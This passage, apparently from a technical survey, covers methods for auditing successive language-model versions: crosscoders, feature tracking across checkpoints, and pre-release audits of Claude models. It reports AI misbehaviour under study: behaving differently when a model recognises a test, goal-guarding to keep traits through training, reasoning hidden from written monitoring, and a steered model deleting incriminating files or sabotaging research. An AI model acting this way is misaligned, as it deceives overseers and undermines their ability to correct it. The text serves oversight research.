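Steering directions and probes carry over to the new model by different rules. A steering direction δ is the difference between two activations, so the forward map's constant b cancels and δ becomes Mδ, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. To reuse a probe, the auditor maps the new model's activation back into the old model's space and applies the probe there. Suppose the forward map turns (x, y) into (x, x + y, 0) and the reverse map turns (p, q, r) into (p, q − p). Steering along (1, 0) in the old model then corresponds to (1, 1, 0) in the new one, while a probe that reads the old model's first coordinate corresponds to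 (1, 0, 0), which is 45° from the steering direction.

An auditor could also keep a single labelled dictionary and fit each new model to it. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this across several model families, though it claims only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models it tested. Both approaches carry old concepts forward, but neither is designed to find a concept that only the successor has.

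### Matching tokens

A crosscoder can look for new concepts, and it has separate directions for each model, so the widths don't have to match. It does need pairs of activations for the same text. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using models with the same tokeniser. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, from February 2026, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken solve it by comparing the text that the tokens spell out:

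1. Skip whitespace and special tokens in both sequences.
2. Compare the next token in each. If the text is the same, pair their activations.
3. If it differs, add tokens to the side with the shorter text until the two sides match. If one model has "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", the second side grows to two tokens.
4. Pair the activations at the last token on each side, here "1989" and "9", since both models have then read the same text.
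5. If no match is possible, stop and keep the pairs found so far.

This aligned 99.2% of 1,000 texts for Llama and Qwen and 99.1% for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

A match only means that the text is the same. One model might still represent a digit at "9" while the other represents a year at "1989". Skipping special tokens may be a bigger loss, because they include the chat-template markers where many of Gemma's chat-only latents were active. The procedure could therefore miss much of what a developer changed about how replies begin.

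### A dictionary in three parts

Jiralerspong and Bricken also changed the crosscoder itself. Ordinary crosscoders favour latents that help to rebuild both models. Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* (DFC) divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. In the main experiments it had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. An exclusive latent reads and rebuilds the activations of its own model only. If z_i is a latent's strength and a_i and b_i are its directions in the two models, the loss is

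‖h_A − Σ z_i a_i‖² + ‖h_B − Σ z_i b_i‖² + α L_aux,

where the first sum runs over A's latents and the shared ones, and the second over B's latents and the shared ones. The last term, with α = 0.03, revives latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens by training them on whatever error remains. The DFC uses BatchTopK with an average of 200 active latents.

The division keeps B's errors from influencing the training of latents dedicated to A. Suppose a latent represents a concept that only A has, and is active at strength 1. On the same texts, B has an unrelated leftover error of (0, 0.2). An ordinary crosscoder can remove a squared error of 0.04 by giving the latent the direction (0, 0.2) in B, so training does this and the latent starts to look partly shared. In a DFC, the latent has no direction in B, so it can lower the loss only by describing A better.

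The effect appears in real models. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an ordinary crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, the 500 latents most specific to Llama still averaged 11% of their total direction length in Qwen.

The drawback is that a dedicated latent's position in the dictionary is no longer evidence that only one model has the concept. The design fixes the latent's direction in the other model at zero, so the relative decoder norm always makes it look exclusive. If both models have a concept, the DFC can give each model its own copy and label both as differences.

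### Recall and false positives in a toy model

The researchers measured this drawback on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Each model had 51 concepts (2.5%) that the other lacked. To imitate a separately trained model, the researchers applied a random linear transformation and a shift to B's copies of the shared concepts. They counted a latent as matching a concept if their cosine similarity was above 0.8.

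After 800 million pairs of activations, the DFC had found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. The gain was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real language models. But the DFC usually had a higher false positive rate too. Some of the false positives were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

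The comparison is a little unfair to designated shared features, because that method uses one direction for both models, while the random transformation gave the shared concepts a different direction in each. The toy model also relates all the shared concepts by a single linear map, and the stitching results suggest that the relationship between real models is less simple.

### Censorship, national pride and copyright

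Jiralerspong and Bricken trained DFCs for real models on 100 million aligned pairs from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. Claude described each latent from the texts that activated it most and flagged potentially concerning latents. The researchers then steered with selected latents.

| Latent | Model (compared with) | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
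| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | Propaganda-like answers | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Qwen3-8B) | Asserts that the United States is superior | No clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B) | Raises copyright concerns about harmless requests | Attempts song lyrics, mostly invented |
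| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (GPT-OSS-20B) | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Claude rated the steered answers to 30 prompts per test. Each latent changed the intended behaviour in its own model, while the corresponding direction had almost no effect in the other model. When the questions were about other countries, steering still produced material about China or the United States, so the two political latents do not represent propaganda or patriotism in general.

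The copyright latent is the best example of discovery, because the researchers had not known about this difference beforehand, whereas they had expected the political differences from earlier work on censorship. The steering evidence for it is weaker, though, because suppressing it made answers much less coherent, and a damaged model may stop refusing for reasons unrelated to copyright. DeepSeek's censorship latent isn't an independent replication of Qwen's, since DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

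The researchers trained five DFCs on the Llama–Qwen pair, varying the random starting point and the share of exclusive latents. The party-alignment latent appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four. Narrower latents appeared less consistently. Those for Taiwan and Hong Kong each appeared in two runs, and one for Chinese lending to poor countries appeared in three. An ordinary crosscoder also found a latent for authoritarian governments and censorship, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative norm.

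### Whether an auditor can get through the list

Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The Llama–Qwen comparison produced 9,262 exclusive latents that were active and interpretable, and Claude flagged 602 of them. If an auditor needs ten minutes per latent to read its examples and steer with it, the flagged latents would take 100 hours and the full set more than 1,500.

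Many of the flagged latents were probably false positives. Both models had "exclusive" latents for hacking, sexual content, jailbreaks and medical misinformation, yet they refused such requests in similar ways. The auditor could save time by checking latents with matching descriptions last.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that extra false positives are acceptable because missing a dangerous latent is worse than checking a harmless one. This holds only if the auditor has time to check every candidate. Suppose one method lists 600 candidates that include 8 of the 10 real differences, and another lists 100 that include 6. An auditor with time for 100 checks would find all 6 with the shorter list, but only one or two by sampling from the longer one.

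An auditor with little time may do better to start with a smaller exclusive share. With 1% of latents reserved for each model, or about 1,310, the DFC still found the party-alignment and American-exceptionalism latents in the only run at that setting. The auditor can later train a DFC with a larger exclusive share to look for narrower differences.

Automatic flagging also shortens the list at the risk of missing relevant latents. The instructions to Claude listed familiar harms such as discrimination, censorship and deception, along with a catch-all for other concerning patterns. Claude would probably not flag a latent for an odd but harmless-looking trait, like the animal preferences in subliminal learning.

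### The exclusivity score

An auditor needs some way to test whether the other model really lacks a latent. Latent scaling isn't directly available, because it looks for the same direction in both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken use stitching instead:

1. Fit a map between the two models on separate text, without using the crosscoder.
2. Translate the latent's direction into the other model.
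3. Steer each model with its own version of the direction at strengths from 0 to 10, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?".
4. Ask Claude to rate how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
5. Subtract the rating from 6 to get the *exclusivity score*.

The researchers sampled 500 latents from each category and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The DFC's exclusive latents tended to score near the maximum of 5, while the ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive latents more often scored near 1. The main political and copyright latents all scored 5.

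But so did latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django, and Llama and Qwen surely both have knowledge of these subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity applies to how a model represents a concept, not to whether it has knowledge of it. A score of 5 therefore means that the map failed to transfer the effect to the other model, which can happen even when that model has an equivalent. Chen and colleagues saw such failures between models of the same family.

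In one published example, a latent made Llama produce text about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen's output also became repetitive in two of the other four examples. This may be because the published formula for translating a direction adds the map's constant b, which should cancel out. If the experiments followed that formula, every translated direction contained the same unrelated component, and many scores may be too high. An auditor can check this by leaving out the constant and rescoring the latents.

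The shared part of the dictionary has better support. The researchers took directions for sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination from Llama, found the ten shared latents closest to each, and combined those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with these combined directions produced similar behaviour. None of the original directions had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any single latent, so the crosscoder had not already learned any of them as a single latent. An auditor could use the same method to transfer a known sycophancy direction to a successor.

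### From unrelated models to successive versions

The DFC was used to compare models from different companies (Llama with Qwen, and GPT-OSS with DeepSeek's model), so using it on consecutive versions of one product is an extrapolation. Anthropic suggests this as a particularly useful application, giving the GPT-4o update as the example, but had not applied the method to frontier models by March 2026.

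A later study, *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026), tested the DFC on successive versions of a model, though both had the same architecture. It compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Steering the trained version with one exclusive latent raised the share of prompts on which it named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. The best result from an ordinary crosscoder was an increase of 70 points, but it took 33 latents. Across all the settings it compared, the two methods did equally well.

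These figures are the best of many combinations, each tested on 40 prompts, and the researchers did not retest the combinations on new prompts. The latent responded mainly to the format of a tool call. Its main advantage for an auditor is that one latent is easier to inspect than 33.

When Shportko and colleagues passed the old version's activations through the crosscoders, the old version named a correct tool on 6.8% of prompts, up from zero, although it never produced the required format. Some of the information about choosing tools was therefore in the shared latents, and an auditor who read only the latents exclusive to the new version would miss it. The researchers did not try to elicit tool use from the old version with better prompts, so it may already have had some ability to choose tools.

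Jiralerspong and Bricken also had trouble with closely related models. In preliminary comparisons of base models and their fine-tunes, they found the matching pairs of exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* comes closer to isolating a change of architecture, because it trained both of its small models on the same billion tokens. Its crosscoder still classed 4,136 of about 23,000 latents as specific to one model, so an auditor should expect a long list of differences even if the successor was trained on the same data. Nobody has examined what those latents represent.

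That study also found that many latents used by both models had directions in the two models with a cosine similarity near zero, and concluded that ordinary crosscoders overestimate what the models share. This doesn't follow, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, and even a concept they share would usually have a cosine similarity near zero.

### Reading the replies instead

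Comparing replies requires no matching of tokens, layers or directions, so it works equally well for a new architecture. Kempf and colleagues compared the models' replies to 1,000 prompts from real users, then checked the differences they found on 500 new prompts. The newer of the two Gemini previews used more tables, and a direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%.

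The SAE-based method that did about as well in their study passed both models' replies through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and compared which of that model's latents were active. Neither method examined the internals of the models being compared, so the result doesn't show that reading replies can replace a crosscoder.

Reading replies reveals only what the prompts bring out. Both methods missed the Gemma model's assumption about its user's gender because the model never put it into words on the test prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. Replies would expose Qwen's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square only if somebody asked about the square or a related subject, but a DFC can pick up a latent for such subjects when the models just read about them.

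An auditor of a new architecture should probably start by comparing the models' replies, which takes little effort, and then use a DFC to look for differences that rarely appear in them. How much the DFC would add is unknown because neither study ran both methods on the same pair of models with a known hidden difference.

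## Following features through many versions: checkpoints, generations and Claude releases

Anthropic announced version 5 of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 June 2026, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September, the date of its *System Card*, and version 5.2 on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An auditor of such a product has to examine a series of versions, and the new version in one audit becomes the old version in the next.

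An auditor who compares each version only with the one before can miss a large change that happens in small steps. Suppose a latent for flattery has an average strength of 1.0 on a fixed set of prompts, each update adds 0.4, and the auditor investigates any change above 0.5.

| Version | Strength of the latent | Change from the previous version | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | – |
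| 2 | 1.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 2.2 | +0.4 | +1.2 |

Every update passes, but by version 4 the latent is more than twice as strong as in version 1. Comparing each version with version 1 reveals the trend but makes it harder to tell when it began. This comparison first raises an alarm at version 3, so the auditor might search only the second update for a cause, although all three updates contributed equally. Comparing only versions 1 and 4 would also miss a mechanism that one update added and a later one removed.

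The total change is also hard to work out from the individual updates. Suppose each of three updates turns a direction by 15°, giving a cosine similarity of 0.97, which is above the required minimum of 0.95. If all three turns go the same way, the direction ends up 45° from where it started, with a similarity of 0.71. If the turns are unrelated, as is likely in a space with thousands of dimensions, the similarity is about 0.97³, or 0.90. If one update reverses another, the total change may be smaller than that from a single update.

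Comparing every pair of versions would answer both questions, but the number of pairs grows from 6 for four versions to 45 for ten. Ten versions would take 450 GPU-hours if each crosscoder took 10, as one did for a small Gemma pair. The latents of the 45 separate crosscoders also would not match one another.

### One crosscoder for several checkpoints

A crosscoder can instead learn from more than two versions at once. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) did this with checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They used three open models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Each latent has one strength, as in a two-model crosscoder, and a separate direction for every checkpoint. They trained each dictionary, which had 16,384 latents, on 400 million tokens of the kind of text its model was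 originally trained on.

The researchers chose checkpoints by tracking how accurately each model matched verbs to their subjects and how similar its middle-layer activations were between checkpoints. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance level, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. An auditor who only reran the grammar test would have had no reason to examine the later checkpoints.

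The researchers then measured when each latent mattered to the task. For a sentence with one correct and one incorrect next token, let

m = log p(incorrect) − log p(correct).

The *indirect effect* (IE) of a latent is the value of m after ablating the latent, minus its normal value. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.6 and the incorrect one 0.2, and ablation makes both 0.4. Then m rises from −1.1 to 0, so the indirect effect is 1.1. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients, which is much faster than ablating thousands of latents one at a time. The *relative indirect effect* of a latent at checkpoint c is its share of the total over all the checkpoints:

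|IE_c| / Σ |IE_k|.

Effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows some of the latents that Bayazit and colleagues found in Pythia.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
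| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The researchers conclude that models begin with latents for particular word parts and gradually build more general ones. The latent for "man" shows why intermediate checkpoints matter. Someone comparing neighbouring checkpoints would conclude that Pythia lost it and later gained a new one, while someone comparing only the first and last would find little change. Another latent may also have served the same function at 4 billion tokens.

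An auditor should read these shares together with the effects themselves. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 give the later version a share of 0.75, even though neither effect matters much. This is one reason the researchers looked only at the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The formula also ignores signs, so a latent that helps in one version and does equal harm in the next gets a share of 0.5 in each, as if nothing had changed. A share near zero may also result from these crosscoders' L1 penalty removing a direction, as happened with false chat-only latents.

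The measure needs a known correct token and a known incorrect one, so it suits an auditor who wants to trace an identified behaviour back through several versions. For refusal, the two tokens could be the typical first words of a refusal and of a compliant answer. The measure would not find a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### How later training weakens or hides a feature

Repeated updates can also damage features that none of them was meant to touch. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe how this happens when a network learns one task after another. They treat a feature as a vector f_i whose length is the strength with which the layer encodes it. Training can rotate this vector or change its length, and either can make the feature harder to read. Their measure of how cleanly a layer represents a feature is its *allocated capacity*,

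C_i = (f_i · f_i)² / Σ_j (f_i · f_j)²,

where the sum runs over all the features in the layer, including feature i. Two perpendicular features of length 1 each have a capacity of 1. If an update rotates one towards the other until their cosine similarity is 0.6, both capacities fall to 1/1.36, or 0.74. If a later update then halves the first feature's length, its capacity falls to 0.41 while the other's recovers to 0.92.

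A feature can also stop working while keeping its full capacity. Suppose later layers read a feature along (1, 0), and an update turns the feature from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The layers now read zero, although the feature is as clean as before. Realigning the reading direction fixes this, but no later layer can restore lost capacity. An auditor's probe can fail for the same two reasons, and the auditor can tell them apart by training a new probe on the new version. If it works as well as the old probe did on the old version, the feature has only changed direction. If it does worse, the feature has probably lost capacity.

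Masip and colleagues worked out which updates are most dangerous in a simplified linear model. Features that the new task never activates stay unchanged. The worst case is a new task that activates the same features as an earlier task but uses them to reach the opposite conclusion. Something close to this might happen if a model were first trained to treat talk of weapons as a reason to refuse, then trained to write crime fiction.

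Unused features can also fade. Many developers train with *weight decay*, which shrinks weights a little at every step unless the training data counteracts it. If each update shortened an unused feature by 10%, no single update would look alarming, but seven would leave it with less than half its original length. The researchers also expect fading to affect deep networks more than rotation does, because any one layer can weaken a feature, while keeping its direction requires many layers to stay coordinated.

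The evidence comes from toy models and from one image-recognition network, in which crosscoders tracked features across successive parts of the CIFAR-10 image set. It is unknown how often safety features in a language model fade this way. Still, the theory suggests including old safety tasks in each audit, even those unrelated to the update.

### Five generations trained on their own output

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* follows a dictionary through a longer chain in language models. The researchers took Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B through five generations, training each generation only on text that the previous one had written. A control chain started from the same model and had the same amount of training, but on fresh human text. By the fifth generation, the perplexity of the self-trained Pythia on real text was 2.13 times the control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times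 the control's. (Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text.)

The dictionary made for the original Pythia reconstructed the self-trained generations worse than the controls, and the gap grew steadily. This happened with three dictionary sizes and three kinds of SAE, and the largest dictionary's reconstruction worsened most. In Gemma, the gap stayed small at layer 5, was moderate at layer 12 and grew large at layer 19. A dictionary check at an early layer could therefore pass while one at a late layer, where features tend to be more conceptual, fails.

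These gaps leave out any drift that both chains share. Pythia's control chain drifted too, and its perplexity rose from 23.2 to about 30 on human text alone. An auditor cares about how outdated the dictionary is in total, which the published gaps probably understate.

The researchers explain the growing error with a simplified dictionary that keeps only the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose activations have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary keeps the first axis. If updates rotate the activations by an angle θ, the extra error from using the old dictionary is

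(4 − 1) sin² θ.

At 15° per update, the loss is 0.2 after one update, 0.75 after two and 1.5 after three. It grows more than sevenfold from the first update to the third, so a good result on the first is weak evidence of a good result on the third.

Retraining the old dictionary briefly on each generation removed most of the reconstruction gap. Measures of how useful its latents were gave a less consistent picture:

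| Measure after retraining the dictionary | Pythia | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Mostly recovered | Almost fully recovered |
| Detecting a concept with a few latents | Still worse than the control | Largely recovered |
| Ablating latents to remove a misleading association | Still worse in most settings | Partly recovered |
| Ablating one concept without disturbing others | No clear damage | No clear pattern |

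In Pythia, a probe that used all the latents did nearly as well as on the control, so the information was still there but was spread over more latents. A small example shows how this can happen without any loss in reconstruction. Suppose French text gives two latents the strengths (1, 0) and German text gives them (0, 1). Rotating the dictionary's directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The dictionary rebuilds every activation as before, and both latents together still separate the languages, but the first latent alone no longer does. (The simplified dictionary allows negative strengths, unlike most SAEs.)

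The experiment is more extreme than what a developer would do, since companies rarely train only on a model's own output. Each chain was also a single training run, so the disagreement between Pythia and Gemma might partly reflect chance.

### Tracking evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has applied some of these methods to its own models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what the company believed to be the first pre-release audit of a leading model's internals. The auditors trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and number of active latents stayed stable on other snapshots, then compared an early snapshot with the final model.

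On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, the features that grew most included ones for false or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. In one test, the auditors measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents. On sycophancy tests, features for factual explanation grew, which fits the drop in flattery that Anthropic saw in the model's replies.

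The increase mattered because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. To check for this, the auditors steered the model away from 14 directions related to fiction or testing and counted its harmful actions.

| Test | Replies that call the situation a test | Harmful actions, normally | Harmful actions, most effective steering | Harmful actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
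|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Steering along ten random features produced no harmful actions on the first test, so the effect depended on which direction the auditors steered. But most of the 14 directions had smaller effects or none, and the auditors tuned the steering strength by trial and error. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning, which Anthropic offers as one explanation for why the model, in one example, deleted incriminating files without discussing it.

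The early snapshot, a third version in the comparison, misbehaved more than the final model under the same steering, and sometimes more than Claude Sonnet 4. Later training had therefore probably improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. An auditor with only the final model could not have separated this improvement from the effect of recognising tests.

The evidence from natural variation was weaker. In 1,000 replies from the early snapshot, the four features helped only slightly to predict which replies were harmful, even among replies that did not mention a test. The features seem to be a small part of what determines the model's behaviour.

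Anthropic thinks that Claude could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that training made this existing ability more prominent. But the choice of dictionary biases the comparison towards this interpretation, as it did in the search for persona latents in GPT-4o. The published comparison also covers only an early and a final snapshot, so it cannot show which stage of training caused the change.

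The auditors also amplified the difference between the output probabilities of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The amplified outputs described more of the scenarios as tests, often earlier, including one where Sonnet 4.5's own output had not mentioned a test. This comparison did not use a dictionary, so it supports the finding independently.

### Descriptions in words for Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors had a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. A *verbaliser* V turns an activation h into a written description, and a *reconstructor* R turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to reduce the error

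‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The description has to contain enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. Even so, the researchers found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested.

In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. The auditors confirmed such findings with other methods, including changing the prompt. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with these descriptions did better than those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

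For comparing versions, a verbaliser's sentences have an advantage over a fixed dictionary because they can describe a combination of ideas that has no latent of its own. But they are harder to count. An auditor can say that latent 500 is twice as strong as before, but must judge whether descriptions such as "suspects a staged scenario" and "notes unusual details" mean the same thing.

### From Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5.2

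Later system cards report that evaluation awareness has continued to grow. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

Anthropic published a score for Mythos 5.2 based on the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

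cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, in either direction or size. The objection seems fair. A model might become more careful in 43% of transcripts, or merely word its answers differently, and the share would be the same. The steering tests on Sonnet 4.5 addressed this question directly, so repeating them on each version would be more useful to an outside reader than the share alone.

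With version 5.1, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". In that version's system card, the company attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to comparisons of the models' internals.

The 5.2 card adds an evaluation of *goal-guarding*, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goal-guarding means behaving in a certain way during training to keep one's goals from changing. It matters particularly in a chain of versions, because a model that did this successfully could keep a trait through several updates while its replies suggested that training had removed it.

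### What written reasoning no longer shows

Auditors can often compare versions by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting activations directly have become more urgent.

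If a new version puts less of its reasoning in writing, a comparison based on the text can show the opposite of the real change. Suppose the old version recognises that it is being tested in 40% of tests and mentions this in 30%, while the new version recognises it in 50% and mentions it in 10%. An auditor who reads only the text would report that awareness had fallen by 20 percentage points, when it had risen by 10.

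### Does each version need a new reader?

Internal measurements can also be hard to compare across versions, because the tool that reads the activations may change along with the model. Anthropic used one SAE for several snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, which is reasonable within a single training run if the SAE passes its checks. Over longer chains of versions, a frozen SAE can fail, and the five-generation experiment suggests trying to adapt it before replacing it. Adapting it also preserves the numbering of its latents, as in stage-wise diffing.

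A natural language autoencoder is more closely tied to one version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both the verbaliser and the reconstructor as copies of the model they read, so a successor would normally get a new pair. That pair may describe the same thought in different words or detect things that the old pair missed.

An auditor can separate a change in the reader from a change in the model by running both readers on both versions, as weather stations do when they replace a thermometer. Suppose the readers find evaluation awareness in these shares of transcripts:

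| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reader | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| New reader | 38% | 43% | 5 points |

Comparing the old reader's result for the old version with the new reader's result for the new version would give an increase of 13 points. Both rows show that only 5 or 6 of those points come from the model. If the differences in the two rows had been far apart, say 0 and 10 points, the auditor would need to look at the transcripts where only one reader found anything. Either reader could be wrong, because each was made for a different version.

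This requires the old weights and activations that both readers accept, which a new architecture may rule out. In that case the auditor can test each reader on its own version with planted examples. Half the prompts could contain a clear statement that the situation is a test, and half could come from real use. If a reader detects a share H of the planted cases and raises false alarms on a share F of the others, the corrected share is

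(observed share − F) / (H − F).

If both readers had a false alarm rate of 10%, and the old one detected 60% of cases and the new one 80%, correcting the observed shares of 35% and 43% would give 50% and 47%. The apparent rise of 8 points would then be a slight fall. These rates are invented, but the observed shares are those for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so the published increase is hard to interpret without knowing how well the investigator's tools worked on each model. Even the corrected figures would be approximate, because planted examples are probably easier to detect than awareness that arises by itself.

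The auditor can also run a test that doesn't need a reader. If both versions recognise a scenario as a test because of one implausible detail, such as an email that conveniently announces a gap in monitoring, the auditor can rewrite that detail and count how often each version changes its decision. These counts mean the same thing for both versions, unlike descriptions of activations.
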